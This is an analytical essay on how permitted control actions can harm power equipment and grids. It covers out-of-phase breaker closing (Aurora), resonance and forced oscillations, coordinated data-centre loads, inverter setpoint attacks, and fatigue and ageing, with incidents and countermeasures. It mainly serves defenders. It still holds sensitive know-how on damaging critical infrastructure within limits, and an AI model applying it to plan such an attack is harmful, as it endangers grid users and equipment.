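On December 3 the crew connected the generator automatically. A neighbouring generator tripped, and the crew found a configuration error in its speed control that seemed to explain the trip. They suspected that the breaker had closed at a somewhat bad angle, but not the worst one. So on December 7 they closed it by hand, watching the dial to get the timing right, but connected the generator exactly 180 degrees out of phase. The grid briefly drove it as a motor. Several protective functions began to respond, but none tripped, and the crew went on to run a planned heating test for 30 hours. They realised what had happened only when they looked at the recorded currents afterwards.

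Nagpal and colleagues concluded that the protection had behaved as designed, because each function detects a different fault and none was meant to detect this one. No one could have felt the jolt either, since the generator is inside a mountain with the switchyard on top. In another case they mention, staff in a control room about 30 metres from the machine noticed nothing and at first reported a perfect connection.

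Inspectors found no damage that they could attribute to the two events. Two sections of insulating bushings failed an electrical test, but nobody could establish why. The generator went back into service, although the engineers could not say how much of its life it had lost. Its survival is less surprising given that design standards require a generator to withstand a full short circuit at its terminals, and the expected twist from a 180-degree closing was about the same for this machine. It also went through only two events, and such stress adds up in a shaft. In another case, an out-of-step closing damaged the rotor of an 800-megavolt-ampere steam turbine generator, which was out of service for 98 days at a total cost of about $16 million.

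These accidents are good evidence for the physics and for the gap in ordinary protection. But besides being unintentional, they did not strictly stay within limits, because the true angle was far outside what the check allows. The check permitted the closing only because its input was false, much as Stuxnet's replayed readings kept the plant's control program from reacting.

### Countermeasures and their costs

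Zeller's main recommendation is a synchronism check on every breaker that can separate a generator from the grid, covering every source of a "close" command, including the manual switch. Several other measures can back it up:

- **Delayed reclosing** makes a breaker wait before it closes again, which gives the generator's own protection time to disconnect the machine. It is cheap, but it has to cover every breaker that could restore the connection, and it does little against a generator that drifts out of step slowly.
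- **Backup supervision** adds a second relay that must also approve the closing. Zeller would give it no communications link and put it in a separate location, so that an intruder who controls the main relay cannot reach it.
- **Rate-of-change-of-frequency relays** watch for the sudden change in speed when a generator loses the grid. They need only local measurements, which suits an owner who cannot see the position of the utility's breaker.
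- **Wide-area measurements** compare precisely timed readings from both sides of the separation. They can detect even a slow drift, but they depend on fast communications.

A command monitor can also count the close commands a breaker receives within a set period, which makes it one of the few protections here that account for repetition.

Which safeguard works depends on the cause. At BC Hydro, a second relay would not have helped if it had used the same voltage transformer, so Nagpal and colleagues recommend separate transformers for the synchroniser and the check relay. BC Hydro also had a relay function that detects an out-of-step closing from the sudden rush of current and disconnects the generator at once. This cannot prevent the first hit but can prevent a long series. The utility had used it for at least 20 years on the breakers that normally connect its generators, but not on the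 high-voltage breaker involved in these events. It judged automatic tripping there to be a safety risk because modern breakers of that type can fail violently when they interrupt such currents. The engineers noted that even a simple alarm could have prevented the second event.

Weiss, in *A major cyber threat to critical infrastructures is from ... the electric utilities*, says the equipment costs under $1,000 per unit. The larger drawback is the risk of shutting down a healthy generator. An analysis by the consultancy Quanta for the utility Dominion Energy predicted that two of the available devices would cause false trips, though Weiss calls some of its assumptions dubious. Zeller also warns that any extra device able to trip a generator can misoperate, and would add one only where existing relays and good security are not enough.

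Suppose a device causes one false trip every twenty years, and each costs $200,000 in lost output. That averages $10,000 a year, far more than the purchase price. If a destructive closing costs $16 million, as in the steam turbine case, the device still pays for itself if it prevents more than one such closing in 1,600 years of operation. The false-trip figures are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack. But preventing accidental closings counts too, and Nagpal and colleagues write that out-of-step closings are more common than many of the faults generators are already protected against.

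Few utilities appear to have adopted protection against Aurora. The Defense Department backed a dedicated device that went from idea to commercial product within months, according to Pederson. But Weiss reported in *The Aurora vulnerability is still being shunned by the electric industry* (2019) that only two utilities had worked with the department on installing and monitoring such hardware. In 2013, Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* stated that "virtually no utilities have taken action". These reports may understate the protection in place, because NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, let each owner choose its remedy. A count of special devices would not include a utility that added synchronism checks or closing delays to its existing relays. In October 2025, Weiss, the most persistent campaigner on the subject,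 still called Aurora an existential threat in *18 years later*.

When members of Congress asked whether the Aurora problem had been fixed, officials and industry experts described their plan for fixing it. Peterson thinks they should have said that Aurora was a small symptom of a larger problem, namely that the controllers running critical infrastructure were insecure by design.

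## How can small periodic commands cause a large oscillation?

In the Aurora test, each badly timed closing of the breaker was violent in itself. Small commands can also do harm, through *resonance*. If they repeat at the natural frequency of a machine or power grid, each push adds to the motion left over from earlier ones. Engineers have recorded large oscillations of this kind on real grids, mostly caused by faulty equipment, but there is much less evidence that the oscillations broke anything.

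### A mass on a spring

The simplest model is a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with friction that resists the motion in proportion to its speed. If *c* is the strength of the friction and a force of size *F* pushes back and forth *f* times a second, the position *x* of the mass follows

*m x″* + *c x′* + *k x* = *F* cos(2π*f t*)

where *x′* is the speed and *x″* the acceleration. Without the force, the mass swings at its *natural frequency*, *f*₀ = √(*k*/*m*)/2π. The *damping ratio*, ζ = *c*/(2√(*km*)), measures how fast that free swing dies away. At zero it never does, and at one the mass returns to rest without swinging at all.

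A steady force would simply stretch the spring by *F*/*k*, the steady deflection. A force that alternates at the natural frequency does more, because it always pushes in the direction in which the mass is already moving. If the mass swings a distance *A* to either side, the force adds energy π*FA* in each cycle, while friction removes π*cωA*², where ω = 2π*f*₀. The swing grows until the two are equal, at *A* = *F*/(*cω*). Since *cω* equals 2ζ*k*, the final swing is

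*A* = (*F*/*k*) × 1/(2ζ)

So the response at the natural frequency is 1/(2ζ) times the steady deflection. The less damping there is, the larger the swing.

A hypothetical five-tonne carriage on a level rail has a natural frequency of 0.5 Hz (one swing every two seconds) and a damping ratio of 0.02. A steady push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram bag, moves it 2 millimetres. If the same push reverses in time with the natural swing, the carriage moves 50 millimetres to either side, 25 times as far. A limit that permits a 100-newton push therefore permits both.

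At other frequencies the multiple is 1/√((1 − *r*²)² + (2ζ*r*)²), where *r* is *f*/*f*₀. For the carriage this gives:

| Frequency of the push | Multiple of the steady deflection | Swing to either side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 1.04 | 2 mm |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.8 | 5.5 mm |
| 0.49 Hz | 18 | 36 mm |
| 0.5 Hz | 25 | 50 mm |
| 0.6 Hz | 2.3 | 4.5 mm |
| 2 Hz | 0.07 | 0.1 mm |

The effect is strong only in a narrow band. Pushing at 0.6 Hz moves the carriage less than a tenth as far as pushing at 0.5 Hz, and pushing much faster hardly moves it because the force reverses before the mass has picked up speed. More damping also greatly reduces the peak multiple, which would be 5 at a damping ratio of 0.1.

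The full swing also takes time to develop. The push adds about 6 millimetres in the first cycle. Friction removes about 12 percent of the swing in every cycle, so the loss starts small and grows until it equals those 6 millimetres, when the swing reaches 50 millimetres. The carriage reaches about 63 percent of its full swing in 16 seconds and 95 percent in 48. If the pushing stops, the motion dies away at the same pace.

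### Twisting shafts and swinging grids

A turbine and its generator behave like heavy wheels on a springy rod. The steel shaft between them twists slightly under load and springs back, so the turbine and generator can swing against each other many times a second while both keep turning. Steel loses very little energy as it twists, so the damping can be far below 1 percent. At 0.2 percent, the formula gives a multiple of 250. The magnetic forces inside the generator can act at such frequencies, though a steam valve is usually too slow. Rotors can also bend in resonance, as a centrifuge's rotor does at its critical speeds.

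On a power grid, the generators' rotors are the masses and the transmission lines act as the springs. When one generator gets slightly ahead of the others, the power flowing over the lines pulls it back. In an *inter-area oscillation*, large groups of generators in one region speed up while those in another slow down, and then the reverse happens, as Maio describes in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. Power flows back and forth between the regions, typically once every few seconds. In a *local* oscillation, a single power plant swings against the rest of the grid.

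Most of the damping has traditionally come from large generators, many of which have a *power system stabiliser*, a control that adjusts the generator's magnetic field to oppose the swing. Damping also depends on the transmission lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a textbook model in which four generators form two groups. Lengthening the lines between the groups from 50 to 150 kilometres cut damping from 6.8 to 2.5 percent. By the formula for a single mass, that would raise the peak multiple from about 7 to 20. A real grid has many natural frequencies and no single spring, so such multiples are only a rough guide, but they show why the same periodic disturbance can be trivial on one day and serious on another.

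### Forced oscillation and instability

In a *forced oscillation*, a periodic outside input keeps the swing going. The swing levels off when damping removes as much energy as the input supplies, and it fades after the input stops. In an *instability*, damping has become negative, so the system adds energy to any swing, even without a periodic input. The swing then grows until equipment disconnects, a control reaches its limit or somebody changes the state of the grid.

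The blackout in the western United States on August 10, 1996, was a case of instability. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe how the loss of two high-voltage lines cut the damping of a 0.25 Hz oscillation from about 8 percent to 2 percent. Further losses made the damping negative. Power swings on the lines between Oregon and California then grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds, doubling roughly every three swings.

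In a milder case on April 6, 2026, operators in the eastern United States switched off a line to work on a switch at one end. Voltage began to oscillate at 0.22 Hz over a wide area that included several solar plants, and the oscillation died out after they switched the line back on. According to the initial analysis, the solar plants' controllers had probably become unstable on the weakened network.

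An attacker must send a long series of commands at about the right frequency to force an oscillation, but a single permitted command may be enough to destabilize a grid that is already close to instability. Defenders also need to know which problem they have, because the remedies differ. Operators can correct instability by adding damping wherever it helps, but the surest way to stop a forced oscillation is to find its source and disconnect it.

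It is hard to tell a forced oscillation from a natural one during an event. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, suggests looking for components at multiples of the main frequency. A natural swing tends to be a smooth wave, while a controller that switches abruptly tends to produce a jagged one, which contains those components. EPRI also warns that a forced oscillation close to one of the grid's natural frequencies can easily mislead operators.

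### The Florida turbine, January 2019

This happened on January 11, 2019, on the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America. NERC's official account, *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), attributes it to a loose electrical connection at one power plant in Florida.

The plant had a steam turbine with a control that protected it from overspeed after a sudden loss of load. The control compared the steam power with the electrical output. If they differed by more than 20 percent, it closed valves to cut off steam to part of the turbine, waited for a preset time and reopened them.

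One of the connections that supplied the voltage measurement failed, so the control calculated an output far below the true one. Because the calculated output didn't match the steam power, the control closed the valves. Steam power and output then fell towards zero, the mismatch disappeared, and the control reopened the valves. Output climbed, the false mismatch returned, and the valves closed again. Each cycle took about four seconds, a frequency of about 0.25 Hz.

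The turbine's output swung by around 200 megawatts from peak to trough for about 18 minutes. Because the Eastern Interconnection naturally oscillates at nearly the same frequency, generators across the whole grid oscillated too, and power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 megawatts.

NERC lists three conditions for a strong resonance: the input is close to a natural frequency, it enters at a place that takes a large part in that natural swing, and the swing has little damping. The first two conditions were met, but the swing was well damped. The oscillation faded quickly after the turbine disconnected, and NERC calculated a damping ratio of 12.9 percent. In the single-mass model, this would give a multiple of only about 4, compared with 25 at 2 percent. The same fault on a poorly damped grid could have caused a much larger oscillation.

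The voltage swing at one 230-kilovolt substation grew from around 4 kilovolts to around 8 over the course of the event, even though the swing in the turbine's output stayed constant. The simple model does not explain this growth, because with so much damping the swing should have reached its full size within about 15 seconds. NERC could not explain it either.

The people involved also did not know where the oscillation came from. Regional coordinators noticed it fairly quickly, but their hotline was out of order, so they phoned each other one at a time and passed on some wrong information. One organisation took generators off automatic control, which made no difference. The coordinators confirmed the source only several hours afterwards. At the plant, operators had an alarm for the lost voltage signal and another for the position of the turbine's thrust bearing, and they could see the valves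 opening and closing. A third alarm, for active overspeed control, went off where they could not see it. After failing to regain control, the superintendent shut the turbine down.

The plant had three redundant devices to calculate the output, and the control system required two of them to agree, but all three took their voltage from the same faulty source. The wiring mistake at BC Hydro defeated three instruments in the same way. The generator's protective relays used a different source, so their readings were correct and did not meet the conditions for a trip.

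No intruder was involved, but as in a within-envelope attack, permitted actions caused the trouble. Closing the valves was the right response to the measurement the control had, but the closures repeated in a rhythm that happened to match a natural swing of the grid. NERC recommends avoiding turbine control timers whose period matches such a swing, and considering a turbine shutdown if such an alarm persists, instead of letting the controls cycle indefinitely.

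### The oscillations before the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. Two large oscillations had crossed the grid in the half hour before, and the investigations treat them as an indirect part of the explanation.

The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted 4 minutes and 42 seconds, at a frequency of 0.6 Hz, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the report of the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Voltage on the 400-kilovolt network swung by up to 30 kilovolts. Red Eléctrica judged that the oscillation was forced and probably came from a malfunctioning control at a solar plant in Badajoz province that was producing about 250 megawatts. Other plants at the same connection point and at nearby substations did not behave this way, and the oscillation stopped when the Badajoz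 plant stabilised.

The operator has an interest in blaming somebody else's plant. The first official European report gave facts but no causes. Working from it, Maio still considered the forced origin uncertain and suggested also testing conventional generators in the area. The final report came out in March 2026. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), the final report also describes a forced oscillation, at 0.63 Hz, and attributes it to a converter, the electronic equipment that connects a source such as a solar plant to the grid.

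The second oscillation started at about 12:19, at 0.2 Hz, a natural frequency at which the western, central and eastern parts of the European grid swing against each other. Voltage swings reached 28 kilovolts. It is less clear whether this oscillation was forced. Maio's slides show its damping turning negative, which would make it an instability rather than a forced oscillation. But Red Eléctrica found that it began with a short 0.6 Hz oscillation, and EPRI found components at multiples of 0.2 Hz, which can indicate forcing. A 0.6 Hz component is ambiguous because it could be a harmonic of the 0.2 Hz oscillation or a return of the earlier one.

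EPRI estimated the grid's damping at 1 percent or less during both Iberian episodes, where good practice is to keep it above 5 percent. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues likewise report values near zero, rising to about 6 percent after the first episode and 4 percent after the second. Such estimates can mislead during a forced oscillation, because a swing that something keeps pushing does not fade, so the calculation returns a damping ratio near zero even on a healthy grid. During the Florida event the estimate was 0.16 percent, and minutes later, with the turbine offline, it was 12.9 percent. The low figures for the first Iberian episode are therefore weak evidence that the grid was poorly damped. Red Eléctrica's figures for the 0.2 Hz swing are stronger evidence, since its damping fell from 20 percent at noon to 5 percent during the 0.6 Hz oscillation.

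Operators responded with a procedure that the Spanish and French companies had worked out after an oscillation in December 2016. They switched on eleven extra transmission lines in Spain, cut exports to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. They also disconnected *shunt reactors*, coils that hold voltage down, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage too low.

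The oscillations died out, but all these steps except the change to the link tended to raise the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line pushes voltage up, and the operators now had more lines carrying less power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, states that the voltage was still within its operating range at that point. Around 12:32 it began to climb fast. Generators disconnected to prevent damage from overvoltage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection drove it higher. The grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large disconnection.

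ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause. It identified several other weaknesses, including renewable plants that did not adjust to changes in voltage, conventional plants that controlled voltage less well than they should have, and reactors that staff had to reconnect by hand. The oscillations ended about ten minutes before the cascade began. They contributed mainly by prompting countermeasures that raised the grid's voltage and left less capacity to control it.

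EPRI is more critical of those countermeasures. Because oscillations kept returning that morning, it concludes that the operators treated the symptoms rather than the cause. It would have relied more on starting generators with stabilisers, such as hydroelectric plants. Two large generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, so it calls for the same caution as Red Eléctrica's. Its point about the cause is still sound, because if a faulty plant forced the first oscillation, extra lines could reduce the swing but could not stop the plant from driving it.

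None of these accounts attributes the oscillations to an attack. They are still worrying for a defender, because a single 250-megawatt plant on a grid that serves two countries could apparently set off a disturbance that required such large corrections.

### Computing loads that swing together

Electricity consumers, like generators, can force an oscillation. A computer that trains an AI model may alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and waiting for data, which takes much less. Many such machines alternating in step would create a large periodic load. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied whether a customer renting machines in a data centre could create such a load deliberately. Each job would look like ordinary, if inefficient, training.

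On a workstation in their laboratory, the researchers found that a well-optimised training job drew nearly constant power, while an unoptimised one switched between high and low power in almost identical cycles. They then ran a larger trial, with permission, on one of the world's twenty most powerful supercomputers, making a number of processors raise and lower their load together. The voltage in the laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation, started to swing at the same frequency.

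The voltage swung by 0.2 volts from top to bottom, less than a thousandth of a 230-volt supply. Alexakis and colleagues attribute the small swing to the modest share of the machine that they used and to the batteries and flywheels that reportedly support it. The trial showed that a coordinated computing load can be detected outside the building, but the swing was far too small to disturb the grid.

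All the larger figures come from models. In one simulated data centre, demand swung by 58 percent of its average when one job, or a set of perfectly coordinated jobs, accounted for all the AI work, but by only 12 percent when many unrelated jobs shared it. A hundred equal loads in step swing a hundred times as much as one, but with random timing they typically swing only about ten times as much, because their swings mostly cancel.

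In a third simulation, three large jobs with similar but unequal rhythms made up 40 percent of the demand, and total demand swung by 29 percent even though nobody coordinated them. The jobs drifted in and out of step every few seconds, so the large swing kept returning. An operator therefore could not conclude that such a pattern was deliberate. Alexakis and colleagues also mention a real case of sustained oscillations from a data centre on the network of Dominion Energy, a US utility.

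In a stand-in model of Saudi Arabia's transmission network, swings of several megawatts drove the simulated generators' controls to their limits. A control at its limit can no longer oppose the swing, so the disturbance grows larger than the usual calculations for small oscillations predict.

Their proposed defence has two parts. The first monitors the energy of the oscillation in the data centre's total demand and traces it to the jobs responsible. The second changes the timing of jobs so that one draws high power while another waits. They tested both in real-time simulation and with *power hardware-in-the-loop*, in which physical equipment exchanges real power with a simulated grid. The method's main attraction is that it works for both accidental and deliberate oscillations, so the operator does not have to prove bad intent before acting. The method also slows computing, and customers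 whose jobs have to wait may well object.

It is debatable whether this scenario is strictly a within-envelope attack. Each job is permitted, and the harm depends entirely on timing, but the attacker in the study has to get around quotas on how much of a data centre one customer can rent. A quota that worked across all of a customer's accounts would leave the attacker much less to synchronise.

### A permitted setpoint that makes a small grid unstable

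An inverter converts direct current from solar panels or a battery into the alternating current of the grid. Its operator sends it *dispatch commands*, which set how much power it should supply. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack*, tested whether false dispatch commands could destabilise a five-inverter *microgrid* (a small local network).

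A microgrid can also oscillate without a periodic command. An inverter's reaction to a small change in voltage depends on how much power it is supplying. At most power setpoints, the reaction helps damp oscillations, but at some it amplifies them. An inverter tuned for ordinary conditions may therefore have a few permitted setpoints at which the microgrid is unstable.

Zhen and colleagues found such a setpoint in an experiment, where one command within the normal dispatch range led to severe oscillations below the grid's own frequency. They used *controller hardware-in-the-loop*, in which the controllers are real but the power circuits are simulated. This gives better evidence than simulation alone, because real controllers have delays and quirks that models leave out. However, the experiment did not test a working microgrid, and no power equipment was at risk.

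Zhen and colleagues write that manipulating arbitrary inverters is ineffective even for an attacker with full control of them, and that changing control settings within permitted ranges may not cause severe instability. The attacker in their scenario had to know which command was dangerous. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the microgrid's communications and could take detailed measurements there, and they describe these powers as an upper bound for testing security, not something to expect at every site. However, an operator could pick the dangerous setpoint by accident, and the range check would accept it.

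### Oscillation and damage

An engineer cannot tell from a swing in megawatts or kilovolts whether a part has broken, because that depends on the stress in the part. The grid can resonate at a frequency where the machine does not. Suppose that a generator's shaft has a natural twisting frequency of 20 Hz. A grid swing at 0.25 Hz is 80 times slower, so the formula gives a multiple of almost exactly 1. The load on the shaft changes, but the twist does not build up.

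Resonance is most likely to damage a shaft when the disturbance matches its natural frequency. The standard example is the Mohave power station in Nevada, where twisting oscillations damaged a generator's shaft in 1970 and again in 1971. As at BC Hydro, no attacker was involved. The shaft had interacted with a transmission line that contained capacitors, and the electrical and mechanical oscillations reinforced each other.

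The recent cases offer no comparable example of damage. In the Florida event, some operators took their generators off automatic control, partly because they feared damage, and others were considering disconnecting larger generators when the oscillation ended. NERC records no damage to any of these generators. In Spain, a control centre reported that a nuclear plant was oscillating strongly and might disconnect. The causes ENTSO-E identifies include generators shutting themselves off, which protection is meant to make them do, and the harm to the public came from the loss of supply. The data-centre and inverter studies both describe the oscillation but don't examine whether it would damage equipment.

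The machines may have suffered wear even though no damage was reported. The Florida turbine's valves, which normally stay wide open, closed once every four seconds for 18 minutes, or about 270 times. NERC's report does not estimate how much of the valves' life this used up.

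## How do permitted actions use up the life of equipment?

Engineers can estimate how much a series of permitted actions, such as the valve closures in the Florida event, shortens a machine's life. For metal parts, they base these estimates on *fatigue*, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause. Heat, friction and chemical change also age equipment, and some of this ageing can result from a steady setpoint slightly nearer its limit, without any repetition.

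### Load swings and cycles to failure

A fatigue crack usually starts where stress concentrates, such as at a scratch, the edge of a weld or the root of a screw thread. Each load cycle opens the crack and lengthens it slightly, so a part can look sound for most of its life. As the crack grows, the stress on the remaining metal rises until an ordinary load breaks it.

To measure fatigue life, testers load identical specimens with a swing of fixed size until they break, then repeat the test with other sizes. Plotting the size of the swing against the number of cycles gives the *S–N curve*. Over much of its range it follows a simple formula:

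*N* = *N*₁ × (*S*₁/*S*)ᵐ

Here *N* is the number of cycles to failure at a stress swing *S*, and *N*₁ is the known number at a reference swing *S*₁. The exponent *m* depends on the material and the shape of the part. It is about 3 for many welded steel joints and higher for smooth metal. With *m* = 3, doubling the swing cuts the life to one eighth.

Take an invented part that survives one million cycles at a permitted swing of 100 megapascals (MPa), with *m* = 3. How long it lasts depends on how often the controller loads it:

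| Stress swing | Cycles to failure | Life at 20 cycles a day | Life at one cycle a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MPa | 8 million | 1,095 years | 15 years |
| 100 MPa | 1 million | 137 years | 1.9 years |
| 200 MPa | 125,000 | 17 years | 87 days |

A part kept within a limit of 100 MPa can have either of the lives in the middle row of the table. Resonance can also enlarge the swing, which moves the part down the table.

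Some steels have an *endurance limit*, a size of stress swing below which they last almost indefinitely in clean, dry conditions. Corrosion can remove this limit, and aluminium has no clear one.

### Counting cycles in an irregular record

Real loads are rarely all the same size. Suppose the load on a part rises from 0 to 50, dips to 40, climbs to 100 and returns to 0. Counting each rise separately gives one of 50 and one of 60, which leaves out the full rise from 0 to 100.

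*Rainflow counting*, which the Japanese engineer Tatsuo Endo and a colleague introduced in 1968, solves this problem. The name comes from the picture of rain running down the roofs of a pagoda. A common version works as follows:

1. Reduce the record to its turning points, here 0, 50, 40, 100 and 0.
2. Look for a swing that lies between two larger ones. The dip from 50 to 40 does.
3. Count that swing as one complete cycle of size 10, remove its two turning points and join up the rest.
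4. Repeat until no such swing remains. What is left here is 0, 100 and 0, one cycle of size 100.

The difference matters because damage rises steeply with cycle size. With *m* = 3, the two rainflow cycles do damage in proportion to 100³ + 10³, or 1,001,000. Treating the four movements as separate half-cycles gives only 671,000, about a third too little. A controller that pauses briefly on the way up therefore barely reduces the damage to the part, though a crude counter would record two gentler loads.

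### Adding up the damage

*Miner's rule* turns the counted cycles into a single number. If a part can survive *N* cycles of a given size, each one uses up 1/*N* of its life. For *n*₁ cycles of one size, *n*₂ of another and so on, the total damage is

*D* = *n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + …

and the rule predicts failure when *D* reaches 1. If the invented part goes through 100,000 swings of 100 MPa and 400,000 swings of 50 MPa in a year, it uses 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 of its life. It should last a little under seven years.

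The rule is useful but rough. It ignores the order of the loads, which can matter a lot. A heavy load may start a crack that later small loads extend, or it may compress the metal around an existing crack and slow the crack's growth. The simplest version also ignores the average load, although a swing does more harm to a part already under tension. If the engineer counts swings below the endurance limit as harmless, the sum will underestimate the damage once a crack exists.

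In tests, parts commonly fail when the sum is between about 0.5 and 2, and sometimes well outside that range. For the invented part, that range means a life of three to thirteen years. Identical specimens under identical loads also differ in life, often by a factor of several. These estimates are good enough for planning inspections or setting a damage budget, but an early failure alone is poor evidence of sabotage.

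### Heating, switching and moving parts

Temperature changes stress a part even when no external force acts on it. When hot steam enters a cold turbine, the surface of the thick rotor heats first, and the cooler metal inside keeps it from expanding freely. In steel, a surface 100 °C hotter than the bulk carries a stress of roughly 340 MPa if it cannot expand at all. The stress reverses during cooling, so each start and stop together make one large stress cycle. An ordinary limit on the heating rate reduces the temperature difference, and therefore the stress, but does not limit the number of starts.

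Some gas turbine manufacturers count each start as a fixed number of running hours. If one start counts as 20 hours, a turbine that starts daily and runs for ten hours ages by 30 hours a day, while one that runs continuously ages by 24.

Power electronics go through much faster cycles. In many of the modules that switch large currents, aluminium wires connect to silicon chips, and aluminium expands several times as much as silicon when it warms. Repeated rises and falls in power strain the joints until a wire lifts off or the solder beneath the chip cracks. In LESIT, a series of tests from the 1990s, the number of cycles to failure fell with about the fifth power of the temperature swing, so doubling the swing cut the life by a factor of about 32. An inverter that alternates between two permitted power levels can wear out these joints sooner than one that stays at the higher level.

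*Short cycling* means switching a machine on and off too often. In a refrigeration compressor, some lubricating oil leaves with the refrigerant at each start, and the bearings may run short of oil if the compressor stops before enough of it returns. Each start also heats the motor and wears the switch contacts. Manufacturers often add timers to limit short cycling, but a timer that requires five minutes on and five minutes off still allows six starts an hour, or about 52,600 a year, compared with 3,650 for a machine that normally starts ten times a day.

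A valve's wear depends on both how far its stem travels and how often it reverses, because the stem rubs against its seals. The valve in the earlier example, which moved ten percentage points every five minutes, covered the equivalent of about 10,500 full strokes in a year. A valve that moves one point every ten seconds covers about 31,500, though an operator would not notice any single movement. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, note that in a simulated system of three water tanks, a tighter tolerance on the water level gives finer control but changes the pump's flow more often, which may lead to a breakdown.

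### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries age both in use and at rest. Four things that a controller can influence matter most:

- **Depth of discharge:** the electrodes swell and shrink as lithium moves in and out of them. Deep cycles strain them more and can crack the particles they consist of. Fresh surfaces then react with the electrolyte and use up lithium.
- **Current:** high current heats the cell and increases the strain. Fast charging, especially in the cold, can also deposit metallic lithium on the electrode, and some of it never becomes usable again.
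- **Temperature:** heat speeds up the unwanted reactions, while cold makes lithium deposits more likely.
- **Time at high charge:** a nearly full cell has a higher voltage, which speeds up several of these reactions even when no current flows.

The effects depend on the battery's chemistry. In *Degradation of Commercial Lithium-Ion Cells as a Function of Chemistry and Cycling Conditions*, Preger, Barkholtz and colleagues (2020) cycled three common types of cell for several years at different depths of discharge, currents and temperatures. All the conditions were within the manufacturers' specifications, but the number of equivalent full cycles before a cell fell to 80 percent of its original capacity varied by thousands.

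But irregular use can wear a battery less than steady use does. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (Geslin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 92 commercial cells, some discharged at a constant current and others in varying patterns that resembled driving. At the same average current and over the same voltage range, the varying patterns extended life by up to 38 percent. An operator who counted every fluctuation as damage would therefore overestimate the wear on these cells. The same operator would miss the ageing of a battery that sits full for months, because it produces no fluctuations.

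### Slow drift

The full battery is a case of slow drift, in which a machine spends too long in a condition it can tolerate only for a while. Unlike fatigue, this damage doesn't require repetition, so rainflow counting finds no cycles and a rate limit has almost nothing to restrict. For example, a metal tube under pressure gradually stretches if it runs too hot, a process called *creep*.

Transformers are the clearest example because a simple rule describes them. Paper insulates their windings, and heat breaks the long molecules that give the paper its strength. Operators can't restore it without rebuilding the windings. For ordinary paper, the loading guide of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives the rate of ageing as

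*V* = 2^((θ − 98)/6)

where θ is the temperature in °C at the hottest point of the winding. The rate is 1 at 98 °C and doubles for every 6 °C. At 110 °C it is 2 × 2 = 4, so one year at that temperature uses as much life as four years at 98 °C. If the insulation of an invented transformer would last 30 years at 98 °C, it would last seven and a half at 110 °C. Paper treated to resist heat follows a different curve, and moisture or oxygen makes either kind age faster.

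A winding can age faster than its average temperature suggests. One that spends half its time at 86 °C and half at 110 °C averages 98 °C, but it ages at (0.25 + 4)/2, or about 2.1, times the normal rate.

The IEC guide allows the hottest point to reach 120 °C in normal cyclic loading, where the formula gives an ageing rate of nearly 13 times normal. This is reasonable because the guide assumes that cooler periods make up for the hot ones, so that total ageing stays normal. A temperature alarm at 120 °C enforces the limit but not the cooler periods. A controller could hold the winding at 110 °C all year, with no cooler periods, and never set off the alarm.

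### The Sayano-Shushenskaya accident

On August 17, 2009, part of a turbine broke loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia, the largest power station in Russia. Water burst into the turbine hall and killed 75 people. There was no attacker, and Nikolai Kutin, head of the industrial safety regulator Rostekhnadzor, said that investigators had ruled out terrorism first, according to Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes* (2009). The accident is relevant here because the official investigation blamed fatigue, and because an automatic control system had repeatedly moved the turbine through a range of output in which it was known to run roughly.

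The Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant had ten turbines of 640 megawatts each. At the water level on the day of the disaster, the rules recommended running each turbine at 570 to 640 megawatts and allowed anything up to 265. They classed the range from 265 to 570 as "not recommended" and forbade only output above 640. In the middle range, the water leaving the turbine forms a rotating, rope-like vortex, and the pressure pulsates. Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), a summary of a talk by the hydropower engineer Don Erpenbeck, compares passing through such a zone to an earthquake. All turbines of this kind have one, and operators try to cross it quickly and rarely.

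Unit 2 had been vibrating more and more since its overhaul that spring. The night before the accident, a fire at another power station disrupted control of the regional grid, and Sayano-Shushenskaya took over keeping the frequency steady by adjusting its output. Unit 2 became the first to respond to each change. In Erpenbeck's account, the operators assumed that the newly overhauled unit was in the best condition and turned off its vibration alarms.

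Fedorov and Petrenya (2021), two members of the official commission, described the investigation's findings in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*, a Russian article on the science of the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant's accident and rebuilding. Between 23:14 and the accident at 08:13, unit 2 crossed the rough zone five times, and it failed on the sixth crossing. They also report a total of 210 crossings under group control, but don't give the period. Each crossing can bring hundreds of load cycles, because the flow pulsates up to a few times a second.

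Eighty steel studs, each 80 millimetres thick, held down the turbine's cover. The official report found fatigue cracks in 41 of the 49 studs that investigators recovered and examined. Engineering New Zealand gives the figure as 41 of all 80, which would understate the damage. In the broken studs with fatigue cracks, the crack had spread through about 65 percent of the cross-section on average. Six studs were intact along their whole length, which suggests that their nuts had worked loose and fallen off before the accident.

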